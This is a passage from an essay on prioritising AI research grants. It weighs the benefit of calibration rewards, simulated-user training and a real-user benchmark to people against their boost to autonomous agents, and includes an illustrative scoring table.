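A funder can turn these considerations into a rough procedure.

1. Name the change. "Better calibration" is a topic, while "subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward" is a change that someone can test.
2. Estimate its spillover ratio by asking how much it would raise the assisted and solo scores on the same tasks.
3. Ask what share of each gain would not come anyway from larger models or companies' own efforts.
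4. Ask who would adopt it, both in products that people use and in autonomous agents.
5. Multiply the gain, the new share and the chance of adoption to get an expected effect for each use. Then rank the proposals by the effect on people minus *k* times the effect on agents.

The weight *k* measures how much the funder minds autonomy. It is 0 for a funder who doesn't mind autonomy at all, and 1 for a funder who would give up one point of help to people to avoid one point of solo gain.

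The estimates below are illustrative. They assume that the three projects cost the same and use the same set of tasks.

| Proposal | Effect on people | Effect on agents | Difference (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | 5 points × 30% × 50% = 0.75 | 5 points × 10% × 90% = 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Training with simulated users | 5 points × 40% × 40% = 0.80 | 2 points × 20% × 50% = 0.20 | 0.60 |
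| Benchmark of what real users achieve | 6 points × 70% × 20% = 0.84 | 3 points × 20% × 20% = 0.12 | 0.72 |

The calibration reward has a spillover ratio of 1 here, because people and agents can both use better confidence estimates. Companies that sell agents have a strong reason to develop it themselves, so 90% of the agents' gain would happen anyway. Adoption by people is less certain, because a product has to display the estimates and readers have to act on them. A project on how models word their doubts, scored by whether readers then check the answers that need checking, might do better.

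The second proposal would train an assistant on whole conversations with a simulated user based on real people's messages. Suh and colleagues' results suggest low spillover, but the table uses 0.4 instead of zero because agents that ask good questions at the start can also do more work alone afterwards. Companies have huge collections of conversations and might well do this training without a grant.

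In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need to consider users at every stage, starting with the choice of data. The two conversation experiments show that late training can still make a difference people notice.

The project's releases matter as much as what it trains. If the researchers publish their simulator and agent developers use it widely, the agents' gain might rise to 4 points. With 40% of that gain new and an 80% chance of adoption, the effect on agents would become 1.28 and the difference would fall to −0.48. A funder worried about autonomy could pay for the assistant and restrict access to the simulator.

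In the benchmark, people would attempt tasks with each model, and graders would score what they achieved. Automatic scores are a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues found that the standard pass-or-fail score for customer-service agents was only weakly related to how real customers judged the agents. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and larger models don't make it faster or cheaper, so the table lists 70% of the benefit as new. The ratio is 0.5 because a developer could raise its users' results by making the model better at everything.

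The benchmark's main weakness is that developers may not use its results. If the chance of adoption falls from 20% to 10%, the difference drops to 0.36 and the benchmark ranks below training with simulated users. A funder should therefore find out whether any developer would use the results before paying for the whole project.

The ranking also depends on how the funder values autonomy. With *k* = 2, the calibration reward scores −0.15 and the other two remain positive. With *k* = 0, or if Mechanize is right that none of the agents' gain would be new, the scores are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.84. The guesses are too rough to rank scores this close, so the funder might as well choose the cheapest.

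Measuring spillover can cost much less than the project itself. Once researchers have trained two versions of an assistant and tested both with people, they can also give both versions long tasks to do alone, which requires no participants. A funder could make this test a condition of the grant.
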